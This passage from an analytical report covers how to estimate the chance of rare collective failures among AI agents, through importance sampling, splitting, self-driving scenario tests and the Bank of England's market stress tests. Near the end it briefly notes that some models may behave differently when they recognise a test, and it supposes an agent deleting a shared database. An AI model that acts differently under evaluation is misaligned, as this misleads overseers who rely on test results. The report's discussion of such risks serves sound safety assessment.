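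The number of events is less reassuring, because it nearly tripled from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021. Even without the 444 events in American Airlines, it almost doubled. Extrapolation requires the frequency, z, as well as the shape, so a curve from 2014 would have been badly wrong for 2021 even if the shape had not changed.

The shape of the loss distribution may also be changing for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring them, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses rise. Pooling several years of such data would understate the current risk of very large losses. Records also contain few severe incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of recorded self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025 are rated negligible or minor, and only three incidents are rated substantial. Extrapolation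 can underestimate even a single model's worst responses, partly because some kinds of trigger may be missing from the record. It did so for all eleven language models tested on toxic prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026).

### Borrowed data and invented disasters

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests that when AI agents have no track record, an analyst can start with data from a comparable process, such as older warehouse robots whose delays are well documented. The analyst assumes that the AI system's delays usually follow the same distribution as the older robots' delays, but with a small probability ε come from a heavy-tailed distribution. The analyst then refits the model as data from the AI system arrive.

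This works well for ordinary delays, but the borrowed data have almost no effect on the estimated chance of an extreme one. That chance is roughly ε multiplied by the chance that the heavy-tailed part exceeds the extreme level, and both numbers come from expert judgement. Raising ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes the estimated chance of disaster ten times as high. Analysts can correct such a guess only slowly, because if ε is 1 in 10,000, they would need about 10,000 new observations to get the first relevant one.

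Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from disasters that have never happened, to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups repeat the exercise, gradually adding events that nobody had imagined before. In an invented example, underwriters put three separate routes to a market collapse at 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1% a year. The total is about 0.8% a year, not counting any route that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the detail can also calm exaggerated fears, because a full account exposes the implausible steps in a story.

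*Dark Speculation* uses American terrorism insurance as its precedent. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. Insurers can estimate those losses from their records of what they cover in the area, and they didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was. *Dark Speculation* would have underwriters estimate the probability as well, but they have no comparable records for a new kind of failure among agents.

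## The view that simulations can be steered towards rare failures

A simulation can produce catastrophic failures that have never been recorded, but with crude Monte Carlo almost every run is uneventful. Supporters of rare-event simulation think analysts should steer runs towards failures and then correct the estimate for the steering. On average, the corrected estimate equals the crude Monte Carlo estimate, and it often takes a small fraction of the computing. It is still an estimate of the probability of failure in the simulator, which may differ from the real probability.

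The idea comes from nuclear physicists who, around 1950, wanted to calculate how many particles would get through a thick radiation shield. Suppose the shield has 20 layers and each stops half of the particles that enter it. Only about one particle in a million gets through, so a straightforward simulation spends nearly all its time on particles that stop early. One remedy, importance sampling, is to make the simulated particles more likely to pass each layer and count each one that gets through as much less than a whole particle. More generally, importance sampling simulates under altered probabilities that make the event common, then weights each run to undo the alteration. The other remedy, splitting, is to replace each particle that passes a layer with two half-weight particles, which then move independently. Half of them stop at the next layer, so the number still moving stays roughly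 constant throughout the shield. Splitting can be used for other rare events by copying the simulation runs that come closest to the event and multiplying the chances of passing each stage on the way to estimate its probability.

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the splitting method in 1951. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces it to unpublished work John von Neumann did on the Manhattan Project, and adds that researchers largely forgot the method until the 1990s.

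### Importance sampling

Let x stand for everything that happens in one run, f(x) for its probability under the real rules, and g(x) for its probability under the altered rules. The analyst simulates n runs under the altered rules and computes

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over the runs that end in failure

The weight f(x)/g(x) is the likelihood ratio. If the altered rules make an outcome ten times as likely, each occurrence counts as a tenth. Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019), in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads once in 80 flips. Raising the chance to one in eight gives about 125 heads in 1,000 flips. Counting each as a tenth gives 12.5 per 1,000, or one in 80. The relative error falls from about 28% to 8%, because the estimate is based on about 125 heads instead of 12 or 13.

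The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true probability p. A failure x occurs with probability g(x) and is weighted by f(x)/g(x), so it contributes g(x) × f(x)/g(x) = f(x) on average. Summing over all failures gives p. Every failure that can occur under the original rules must also be possible under the altered rules, or the sum will omit its contribution.

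A method that is right on average is of little use if its individual estimates vary widely. Suppose that each of 100 agents independently has a 5% chance of selling in a given hour, and that the market collapses if at least 20 sell. The chance of a collapse is about one in 9.5 million. The table shows the result of simulating 1,000 runs with different chances of selling and weighting them correctly.

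| Chance of selling in the simulation | Share of runs that collapse | Standard deviation of the estimate, as a multiple of p |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (crude Monte Carlo) | 1 in 9.5 million | 98 |
| 20% | about half | 0.08 |
| 50% | nearly all | 1,240 |

When each agent's chance of selling is set to 20%, 1,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as 1.6 billion crude Monte Carlo runs would. At 50%, the estimate is far worse than crude Monte Carlo's, even though nearly every run ends in a collapse, because real collapses would mostly involve 20 to 22 sellers and these runs typically have about 50. A run with exactly 20 sellers occurs less than once in two billion runs, and is weighted as 200 collapses when it does. Without such a run, the estimate is usually around 10⁻²⁰, which is about ten trillion times too low.

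The 1,000 runs would not reveal the mistake. Dean and Dupuis (2007) warn in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* that importance sampling can do much worse than ordinary simulation, and that the instability may stay hidden until the analyst has generated a huge amount of data. The perfect choice of altered rules would produce only failures, in their true proportions, and would have no error. But its formula contains p, the number the analyst is trying to find, as Ansari, Mazhari and colleagues (2020) show in *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting*.

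Language models make the choice harder because a run involves many random steps. A model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to a list of probabilities. If 1,000 agents each make 100 calls and write 200 tokens a call, one run contains 20 million picks, and its weight is the product of 20 million ratios. Suppose the altered rules move each ratio only about 0.1% above or below 1. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so an unremarkable run can count almost 90 times as much as another, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Researchers have applied importance sampling to the outputs of a single model, where there are far fewer picks to correct for.

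Altering a few events around the agents is easier than altering the agents themselves. If a convincing false headline appears in one run in 10,000, the analyst can insert one in half of the runs and give those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weight then depends on a single ratio. This works well for collapses that start with a false headline, but it doesn't make other collapses easier to find.

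### Splitting

Splitting leaves all the probabilities alone. The analyst chooses a score, a number that measures how close a run has come to disaster, and a series of rising levels for it. In a market, the score might be the largest fall in price so far, with six levels between 3% and 20%. Call the events of reaching them B₁ to B₆, where B₆ is the disaster itself. A run that reaches one level must have reached all the lower ones, so

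p = P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(B₃ | B₂) × … × P(B₆ | B₅)

Here P(B₂ | B₁) is the chance of reaching the second level given that the run has reached the first. Each factor can be fairly large even when p is tiny. If all six are 1/10, p is one in a million.

The analyst starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. The computer saves the state of each of these runs when it reaches that level, then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each. About 100 of the new runs reach the second level, and the process repeats up to the sixth. The estimated probability of the failure is the product of the six fractions of runs that reached each level.

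Each fraction has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. If the stages are independent, the variances add up to roughly 0.054, and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million full runs for the same error. Splitting needs 6,000 runs, 5,000 of which start partway through. At the invented price of $100 a run used earlier, splitting would cost at most $600,000, compared with $1.85 billion for crude Monte Carlo.

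For a relative error of 10%, the same calculation gives:

| Probability per run | Levels of 1/10 | Runs with splitting | Full runs with crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 3,600 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 14,400 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 32,400 | about 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 72,900 | about 100 billion |

If the event's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, crude Monte Carlo needs a thousand times as much computation, but splitting needs only slightly more than twice as much.

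These figures assume that all runs reaching a level are equally likely to end in disaster. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) derives the variance without that assumption. The formula has an extra term for each level, which grows as the runs' probabilities of disaster differ more. Splitting is still unbiased when the probabilities differ, but the error can be much larger than 23%.

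Splitting has two practical advantages over importance sampling. The analyst needs no access to the probabilities inside the simulator, only the ability to stop, copy and restart it. And each copy counts as at most one run, so a single run can't count as 200 collapses, as it can with importance sampling. But if every run that reaches a level is copied the same number of times, poorly chosen levels can make the number of copies grow out of control, as Dean and Dupuis explain. Fixing the total at 1,000 a stage, as above, prevents this. If the levels are too far apart, there may be no survivors to copy, and the estimate is then zero.

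### Letting the runs set the levels

Placing levels well requires knowing roughly how likely a run is to get from one to the next, which is seldom possible in advance. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, proposed choosing them during the simulation. The resulting method, adaptive multilevel splitting, works as follows:

1. Simulate N runs to the end of the period, and set the running estimate to 1.
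2. Record the highest score that each run reached.
3. Take the k-th lowest of these highest scores as the current level. If it is at or above the score that defines disaster, go to step 7.
4. Delete every run whose highest score is at or below the level. If this deletes K runs, multiply the running estimate by 1 − K/N. If no runs are left, the estimate is zero and the procedure ends.
5. Replace each deleted run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor's score first exceeded the level.
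6. Continue each copy to the end of the period with fresh randomness, then return to step 2.
7. Multiply the running estimate by the share of the N runs that reached disaster.

With 1,000 runs and 100 deletions a round, the running estimate shrinks by a tenth each round, so reaching a one-in-a-million event takes about 131 rounds. Under ideal conditions, this takes about 14,000 runs in total and gives a relative error of about 12%. Six fixed levels would need about 22,000 runs to achieve the same error. But the rounds must happen one after another, which can take a long time if a single run lasts hours.

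Step 4 deletes all runs that tie at the current level, so K can be larger than k. With agents, a score such as the number that have failed takes only whole values, so many runs tie. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, found that how ties are handled strongly affects the quality of the results. They proved that the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of runs if ties are handled properly. Earlier proofs had covered only the ideal score, which is the chance of disaster from the current state.

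### Loan defaults, blackouts and epidemics

Researchers have tried these methods on several systems with many linked parts. In *Interacting particle systems for the computation of rare credit portfolio losses*, Carmona, Fouque and Vestal (2009) simulated 125 companies with loans. Each company started with a value of 90 and defaulted if that value fell to 36 or below. The values tended to move together and became more volatile at the same time. In 100,000 crude Monte Carlo runs over one simulated year, the runs almost never produced 80 or more defaults, so the estimated probability of any particular number of defaults in that range was usually zero.

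Carmona and colleagues used a method related to splitting that copies runs at fixed times, 20 times a year, and favours those in which companies have recently fallen to new lows. It produced estimates for these extreme losses with 200 runs at a time. Comparing 200 runs with 100,000 overstates the method's advantage, because each of the 200 takes more computation. Each setting also covers only a narrow range of losses, so the researchers had to repeat the simulation with several settings and pick the best one for each number of defaults.

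They also tested the method on a single company, for which an exact formula exists. With 20,000 runs each, crude Monte Carlo failed for probabilities below about 10⁻⁴, while the copying method worked down to about 10⁻¹⁴. This is good evidence that the method can estimate very small probabilities. The 125-company model provides weaker evidence about cascades, because its companies are exposed to the same shocks but one default does not cause another.

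In a power grid, the failure of one line can overload others and start a cascade. *Splitting method for speedy simulation of cascading blackouts* (Kim, Bucklew and Dobson, 2013) applied splitting to the successive stages of a blackout and quickly reached large blackouts. *Efficient Splitting Simulation for Blackout Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested splitting on a standard model grid with 118 connection points and also used it to find the links whose failure was most likely to lead to a blackout. A similar analysis of agents could show which shared service or group of agents most often starts a collapse, which may be more useful to an operator than the probability of a collapse.

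Ansari and colleagues estimated the chance that so many generators break down that a grid cannot meet demand. In the rarest case they tried, splitting gave a probability of 1.70 in 100,000 after about 40,000 evaluations, while crude Monte Carlo gave 1.79 in 100,000 after 5 million. But the generators failed independently, so this was a much easier problem than a cascade.

The results for epidemics are less encouraging. Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues (2013), in *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis*, compared the methods on several disease models. Epidemics resemble cascades among agents because each case can cause more. Importance sampling worked in a population of 10, but the likelihood ratios caused numerical problems in a model of a smallpox outbreak among 120 people, and the researchers stopped using the method for larger populations.

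They then used splitting on a model of HIV in Cuba to estimate the chance that the total number of cases would pass various thresholds. As a check, they ran a million crude simulations and divided them into 1,000 batches of 1,000.

| Threshold (cases) | Crude estimate | Crude batches with no such epidemic | Splitting estimate, with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 3.4 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.5 in 1,000 |
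| 8,800 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 84.4% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 9,000 | 14 in a million | 98.6% | 4.3 in a million |

The standard errors that Clémençon and colleagues report give little support for their view that the method is promising. At the highest threshold, the standard error of the splitting estimate was about ten times the estimate, a slightly worse ratio than that of a crude batch of 1,000 runs. This is probably because they kept only the best 1% of runs at each stage, so each new stage started from about ten runs.

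In another of their models, splitting gave an estimate that looked precise but was wrong. Crude simulation put the chance of a large outbreak at 1.44%, while one version of splitting put it at 0.091%, with a standard error of only 0.028 percentage points. The splitting estimate was about 16 times too low because the selection was too strict for the model's fixed number of steps. Keeping 95% of runs at each step instead of 50% raised it to about 1.4%. The researchers could spot the error only because large outbreaks were common enough to count in crude simulation.

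### What a population of language-model agents requires

These studies model companies, generators and patients with a few equations. Dean and Dupuis did the same for queues, and 20,000 runs of their simulation could take only a few seconds. Agents built on language models are harder to copy and take much more computation to run.

Copying a simulation requires the full state of the population at one moment. This includes each agent's context (the text the model currently has in front of it), its stored memory and files, any messages or orders in transit, and the state of the environment, such as all the standing orders in a market. If 1,000 agents each have 50,000 tokens of context, at about four characters a token, the text comes to about 200 megabytes. That is easy to save, but the models may have to process it again for every restarted copy. Systems outside the simulator are a bigger problem.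 An analyst can't rewind a live website or another company's server, so the agents have to use simulated versions of them.

The copies must be able to take different paths. If operators set a language model to choose the most likely token every time, ten copies would do almost exactly the same thing unless something random happened around them. They would provide only as much information as one run, but the error formula would count them as ten. The same problem arises if the simulator saves the state too late, for example after every agent has decided to sell, because every copy then ends in collapse whatever random numbers it receives.

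Even with good randomness, many of the final runs may descend from a few of the original 1,000, so the safest way to measure the error is to repeat the whole procedure from the start. Ten repetitions of the six-level example would cost up to $6 million, and averaging them would cut the ideal error from 23% to about 7%. With 150,000 agents at the same price per call, a run costs $15,000 and a single repetition of the procedure up to $90 million. Splitting makes an otherwise impossible calculation feasible for a population of 1,000, but at these prices most organisations could not afford it for a population the size of Robinhood's.

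### Choosing the score

In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) describe the choice of score as the main factor in the efficiency of splitting. For some engineered systems, software can produce a score automatically. Budde and colleagues derive the score from a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures make the whole system fail. A population of agents has no such diagram, because the harmful combinations depend on what the agents choose to do.

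A score can seem reasonable and still perform badly. Dean and Dupuis discuss two queues in which customers who finish waiting in one join the other. The event is that both queues exceed some limit at the same time. Earlier researchers had found that the length of the shorter queue performs very poorly as a score, although it is the obvious choice because both queues have to be long. It gives the same value to queues of 5 and 5 as to queues of 5 and 25, even though the second pair is much closer to the event. A weighted sum of the two lengths works far better. Using it, 20,000 runs estimated the event's probability as 2.66 × 10⁻²³ in one version of the problem, where the true value is 2.64 × 10⁻²³. Dean and Dupuis could derive these weights from the mathematics of queues, but no comparable theory exists for language-model agents.

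The most serious danger is a score that tracks one route to disaster and misses another. Suppose a simulated market collapses in an average of ten out of every 10 million runs. One of those collapses comes from a slow slide in prices, in which each fall prompts more selling. The other nine come from crowding. In one run in 10,000, most agents borrow money to buy the same asset while its price stays stable, and in 0.9% of those runs they all sell at once.

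An analyst who uses the fall in price as the score will copy the runs that are sliding and delete the calm ones, including those with crowding. Nearly every repetition will give an estimate close to one in 10 million. Because these estimates agree, the result will look precise, but it is ten times too low. The method is still unbiased, because about one repetition in 1,100 includes a sudden collapse among its first 1,000 runs and gives an estimate of around one in 1,000. Few analysts would run enough repetitions to see such an estimate, and those who did might dismiss it as an error.

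The flash crash of 2010 shows that this worry is realistic. Standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk by more than half before the large sale began, and a score based only on price would not have reflected that decline. A better score would combine the fall in price with the number of remaining buyers, and perhaps with the share of agents holding the same position. For a robotaxi fleet, the number of unanswered requests for help would be a natural score, but it would miss a jam that starts with flat batteries.

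Bréhier and colleagues recommend running the method with several scores and comparing the answers. Since every score gives the right answer on average, a clear disagreement means at least one has had too few repetitions. In their experiments, the confidence intervals from different scores sometimes failed to overlap for this reason. In the invented market, a score that measured crowding would give an answer about nine times as high as the one from the price score, which would reveal the mistake. The comparison fails if every score misses the same route, because the answers would then agree but all be too low.

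## The view that chosen scenarios should be tested

Engineers who test self-driving cars have also found counting failures too expensive. Many now choose the situations that worry them and test the car in each one. Supporters think a developer can find and fix most weaknesses this way before anyone works out how often each situation arises. Some researchers estimate those frequencies afterwards and use them to calculate a probability of failure. Financial regulators also test chosen scenarios, but usually without assigning them probabilities.

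### Too many miles to drive

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car has a failure rate of F per mile, the number of miles it must drive without a failure to show this with confidence C is

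n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

With a confidence level of C = 0.95 and a death rate of F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, n is 275 million miles. This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of runs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need to drive for about 12.5 years without a death. To estimate the death rate to within 20% with the same confidence, the cars would have to be involved in (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

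By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the smaller of the two distances. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The comparison is also rough, since the national rate includes freeways and Waymo's safety figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas. The record is long enough to compare more common harms. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers in the same places.

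None of this is strong evidence about the fleet as a whole. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance during a blackout has not crashed, so the San Francisco stoppage barely affects these figures. Miles are also the wrong unit for such an event, because each blackout tests the whole fleet once, and 271.3 million miles include very few citywide blackouts.

### From a worry to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Verification of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) sets out three steps for turning a general worry into a specific test. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "another car cuts in on a motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and another car that is up to 15 metres a second slower. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as a gap of 25 metres and a speed difference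 of 10 metres a second, and can then be run in a simulator or on a test track.

The tester also needs a rule for passing that allows for unavoidable crashes. A common rule compares the car with a careful human driver. Suppose, as an invented standard, that this driver reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver is closing on another car at 10 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before braking starts and by about 7 more before the speeds match. A self-driving car that starts with a 25-metre gap and still hits the other car therefore fails. With a 12-metre gap, the careful driver would have crashed too, so the crash doesn't count as a failure.

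ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, bases a safety evaluation on scenarios of this kind. It groups dangerous scenarios by whether the problem arises in the car's perception, the behaviour of other traffic or the control of the car's own motion. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The simulators must meet credibility criteria, and makers must keep reporting on performance after release.

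The rules leave the maker a good deal of freedom. Minutes of an earlier meeting, posted by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describe the drafts as relying more on the maker's safety management, monitoring in service and safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) than on strict tests with pass marks. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which makers would explain how they apply the idea of a careful driver, and could use either a reference driver or a description of careful behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Two makers could then meet the same rule by different standards. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

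The careful driver standard also judges only one car at a time. Human driving has no obvious equivalent of a fleet whose cars all stop at different junctions within the same hour, so a regulator would have to set some other limit, such as the number of junctions that one company's cars may block at once.

### Putting the frequencies back

Passing 990 of 1,000 tests doesn't mean that a car crashes on 1% of its trips, because testers deliberately choose hard cases. To get a crash rate, an analyst multiplies how often each scenario occurs on real roads by the chance of a crash when it does, and adds up the results. In this invented example, the scenario that the car handles worst matters least:

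| Scenario | Times met per 100 million miles | Chance of a crash each time | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| A load falls off the lorry in front | 2 | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |

The total is 1.7 crashes per 100 million miles, but any scenario missing from the table adds nothing to it. If the car also meets an unlisted scenario five times in that distance and crashes every time, the true rate is 6.7, almost four times the estimate.

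Researchers have automated this sum by letting simulated traffic produce the scenarios. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its camera images, on a simulated highway. They built a model of ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers, then used importance sampling to make dangerous traffic more common. They also ran crude Monte Carlo as a check, and their method needed between 2 and 20 times fewer simulations.

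A speed-up of that size is useful but modest. One difficulty is that the weights vary wildly if the analyst alters every decision by every vehicle, as the weights do with language models. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, altered only a few decisions. Almost all the time, their simulated drivers choose each manoeuvre as often as real drivers do in recorded data. At each moment, the program multiplies how often a real driver would make a given manoeuvre by how likely it is to cause a crash with the car being tested. The product is usually close to zero, so the program does not change the traffic. When it is high, the program makes that driver more likely to carry out the manoeuvre and gives any resulting crash less weight.

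In highway simulations, the method gave the same crash rates as unaltered traffic with several orders of magnitude less driving. However, the program needs a rough model of how the tested car will react so that it can judge in advance which manoeuvres are dangerous. If that model is poor, the program wastes simulation on the wrong moments.

Letting the simulated drivers learn by trial and error when to cause trouble would be simpler, but it runs into what Liu and Feng (2024) call the "curse of rarity", in an article of that name about autonomous vehicles. Most moments of driving contain no information about crashes. The few that do are harder to find when a traffic scene has more variables, and the learning program's estimates are mostly noise. If only 10 of the 1,000 steps in a drive can affect whether there is a crash, the other 990 add noise to the estimates without adding information.

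In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) cut every moment that was not critical to safety from the training data and joined up what remained. The drivers trained on this data made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The researchers compared the resulting crash rates with those from ordinary simulated traffic, then drove a real car around a highway track and an urban track while feeding its software simulated vehicles.

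The agreement between fast and slow simulations confirms that the correction works, but not that the simulated drivers behave like real ones, and a research car has no record of hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to check this against. Car testers at least have recordings of how people drive. Doing the same for trading agents would require knowing how often the agents meet each kind of situation, and those frequencies change whenever customers switch to a new model. Altering only a few critical decisions should still work for trading agents, because it keeps the weights stable.

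### A whole market in one scenario

The driving tests put one system among simulated people. The Bank of England (2024) came closer to testing a population. It asked each of about 50 real firms what it would do in an imaginary two-week crisis, then checked whether the answers were compatible. The firms were banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade.

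The scenario began with a sudden geopolitical shock. Over ten working days, the interest rate on British government bonds, known as gilts, rose by 1.15 percentage points. The extra interest that investors demand to hold sterling bonds from sound companies rose by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund went bust. Firms reported their responses day by day. The Bank added these up, scaled them to the whole market and looked for plans that relied on another firm doing something it was not going to do. In a second round, the Bank made the scenario worse, partly to reflect the firms' responses, and asked them to reconsider.

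The clearest mismatch was over repo, a form of short-term borrowing in which a firm hands over bonds as security. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as one way to raise cash urgently. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused. The banks had enough money, but they were worried about who might default next. Each side's plan was sensible by itself, and testing either side alone would not have revealed the problem.

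The sterling corporate bond market came under the most strain. Pension schemes, funds, insurers and banks wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of bonds from sound companies, in a market that normally trades about £1 billion a day. Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion, and other buyers would have been slow to arrive. The Bank concluded that the market would seize up until prices had fallen much further. But it found no evidence that these price falls would trigger significant further sales, so the exercise did not produce a self-reinforcing collapse like the one in cryptocurrencies in October 2025.

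The gilt market held up, but narrowly. Sales used up 70% of what banks would buy before demanding better terms, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. The firms had based their answers on their positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By November 2024 they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by a tenth, the funds might now sell up to £5 billion more gilts, enough to exhaust the banks' willingness to buy. The reassuring result for gilts was therefore out of date when the Bank published it, 17 months after launching the exercise.

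The Bank describes its scenario as hypothetical and "not a forecast", and gives no probability for it. This restraint is justified because the results depend on what firms say they would do, and firms can be badly wrong even about routine matters. Their typical estimate of the extra collateral clearing houses would demand from them was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. The sample also leans towards large firms. A second exercise, on private markets, has 46 participants and will not produce its final report until 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026).

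### The same exercise with AI agents

In April 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee, which had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, that it was running scenarios and simulations of AI risks. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once and deepen a sell-off. In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same triggers, they could amplify price swings in a crisis. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find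 out which design features of agents lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

AI agents would remove one weakness of the 2024 exercise, because a regulator with access to them could observe how they act in the crisis instead of asking their owners what they would do. The regulator could also repeat the crisis many times, which makes counting affordable again. Suppose a simulated market of 1,000 agents collapses in one out of 20 runs after a particular shock. Estimating that chance to within a relative error of 10% takes about 1,900 runs, which would cost $190,000 at the hypothetical price of $100 a run used earlier. If records suggest that such a shock comes once in 20 years, the chance of a collapse by this route is about 0.25% a year. The estimate of how often the shock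 occurs, which comes from history, is usually less reliable than the collapse rate measured in the simulation.

But agents can behave differently in a test. Breeden mentions evidence that some models do, and a simulated market could be misleadingly calm if every agent had worked out that the crisis was fake. This is one argument for moving tests gradually into the real world. In their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that slowly increase the harm a failure could do. An organisation might begin in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of its systems, then move to a limited release before deploying all its agents. At each stage it would combine simulations with records of real use, comparisons with the system the agents replace, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the agents fail. Reid and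 colleagues consider each method imperfect and put more trust in a conclusion that several of them support.

Expanding in stages limits the damage from a surprise, but the early stages can be too small for one to occur. In the invented robotaxi fleet described earlier, ten operators could keep up with about 600 cars during a blackout. A company that expanded from 50 cars to 200, then 500, then 1,000 could have a blackout at every stage and see no jam until the last. It would do better to watch the operators' workload. At 500 cars, they would already be busy 83% of the time during a blackout, so the company could tell that doubling the fleet would overload them.

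The advice from Reid and colleagues is also meant for organisations that control all the agents involved. No single organisation designs the agents that Robinhood's customers connect to the market, but a broker could cap the number of agents or the size of their trades and raise the caps in steps.

### What the list leaves out

Critics object that a list of scenarios covers only what its writers thought of. Learned adversaries help a little, since they can find combinations of manoeuvres that nobody wrote down. But they can only combine what the simulator contains, so they will never produce a blackout in a simulator that doesn't model power cuts.

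The objection is more serious for populations, because a listed scenario can still be tested at the wrong scale. Testing how a car handles a dark traffic light is an easy idea to come up with, but in San Francisco the trouble came from many cars meeting dark lights at once. Neither the 2018 highway study nor the accelerated tests that followed would find a problem like this, since each measures how often one automated car crashes among simulated human drivers.

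Tests of one vehicle can't even distinguish a harmless fault from a disastrous one. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day, which does little harm. If they all come from a single fault in the shared software, nothing happens for years and then the whole fleet stops at once. A tester with one car would measure the same rate in both cases.

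Supporters of scenario testing can reply that it aims to make the system safer, and that a known weakness can be fixed without knowing its probability. Waymo did not need to estimate how often blackouts happen before changing how its cars respond to one. British regulators did the same after a jump in interest rates in 2022 forced pension schemes and the leveraged funds they invest in to sell about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks. They told the funds to hold larger reserves. In the Bank's 2024 exercise, which used a slightly smaller jump, the schemes and funds sold only about £1.5 billion of gilts.

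The same exercise also showed that repairing one market had moved some of the pressure to another. The funds were so keen to rebuild their reserves that they called on pension schemes for £16.5 billion, and the schemes raised much of it by selling other assets, including the corporate bonds that nobody wanted to buy. Regulators could see this only because they tested the whole system again after the repair.

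Probabilities are also harder to avoid than the reply suggests. The reserves have to cover a rise in interest rates of about 2.5 percentage points. Reserves for a rise of 5 points would be safer but tie up far more money, so whoever chose 2.5 was judging, at least roughly, how likely a larger rise is. An operator with twenty known weaknesses and the budget to fix five has to make the same kind of judgement.

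## The view that estimates should start from a single model

Supporters of this view point out that even a large population of agents consists mostly of copies of a few language models, and that a collective failure often begins with one rare act, such as an agent deleting a shared database or selling everything its owner holds. An analyst can first estimate the probability of that act by querying one model as often as the budget allows, without assembling a population. If each call cost $0.001, 100 million calls would cost $100,000, while 100 million runs of 1,000 agents making 100 calls each would cost $10 billion.

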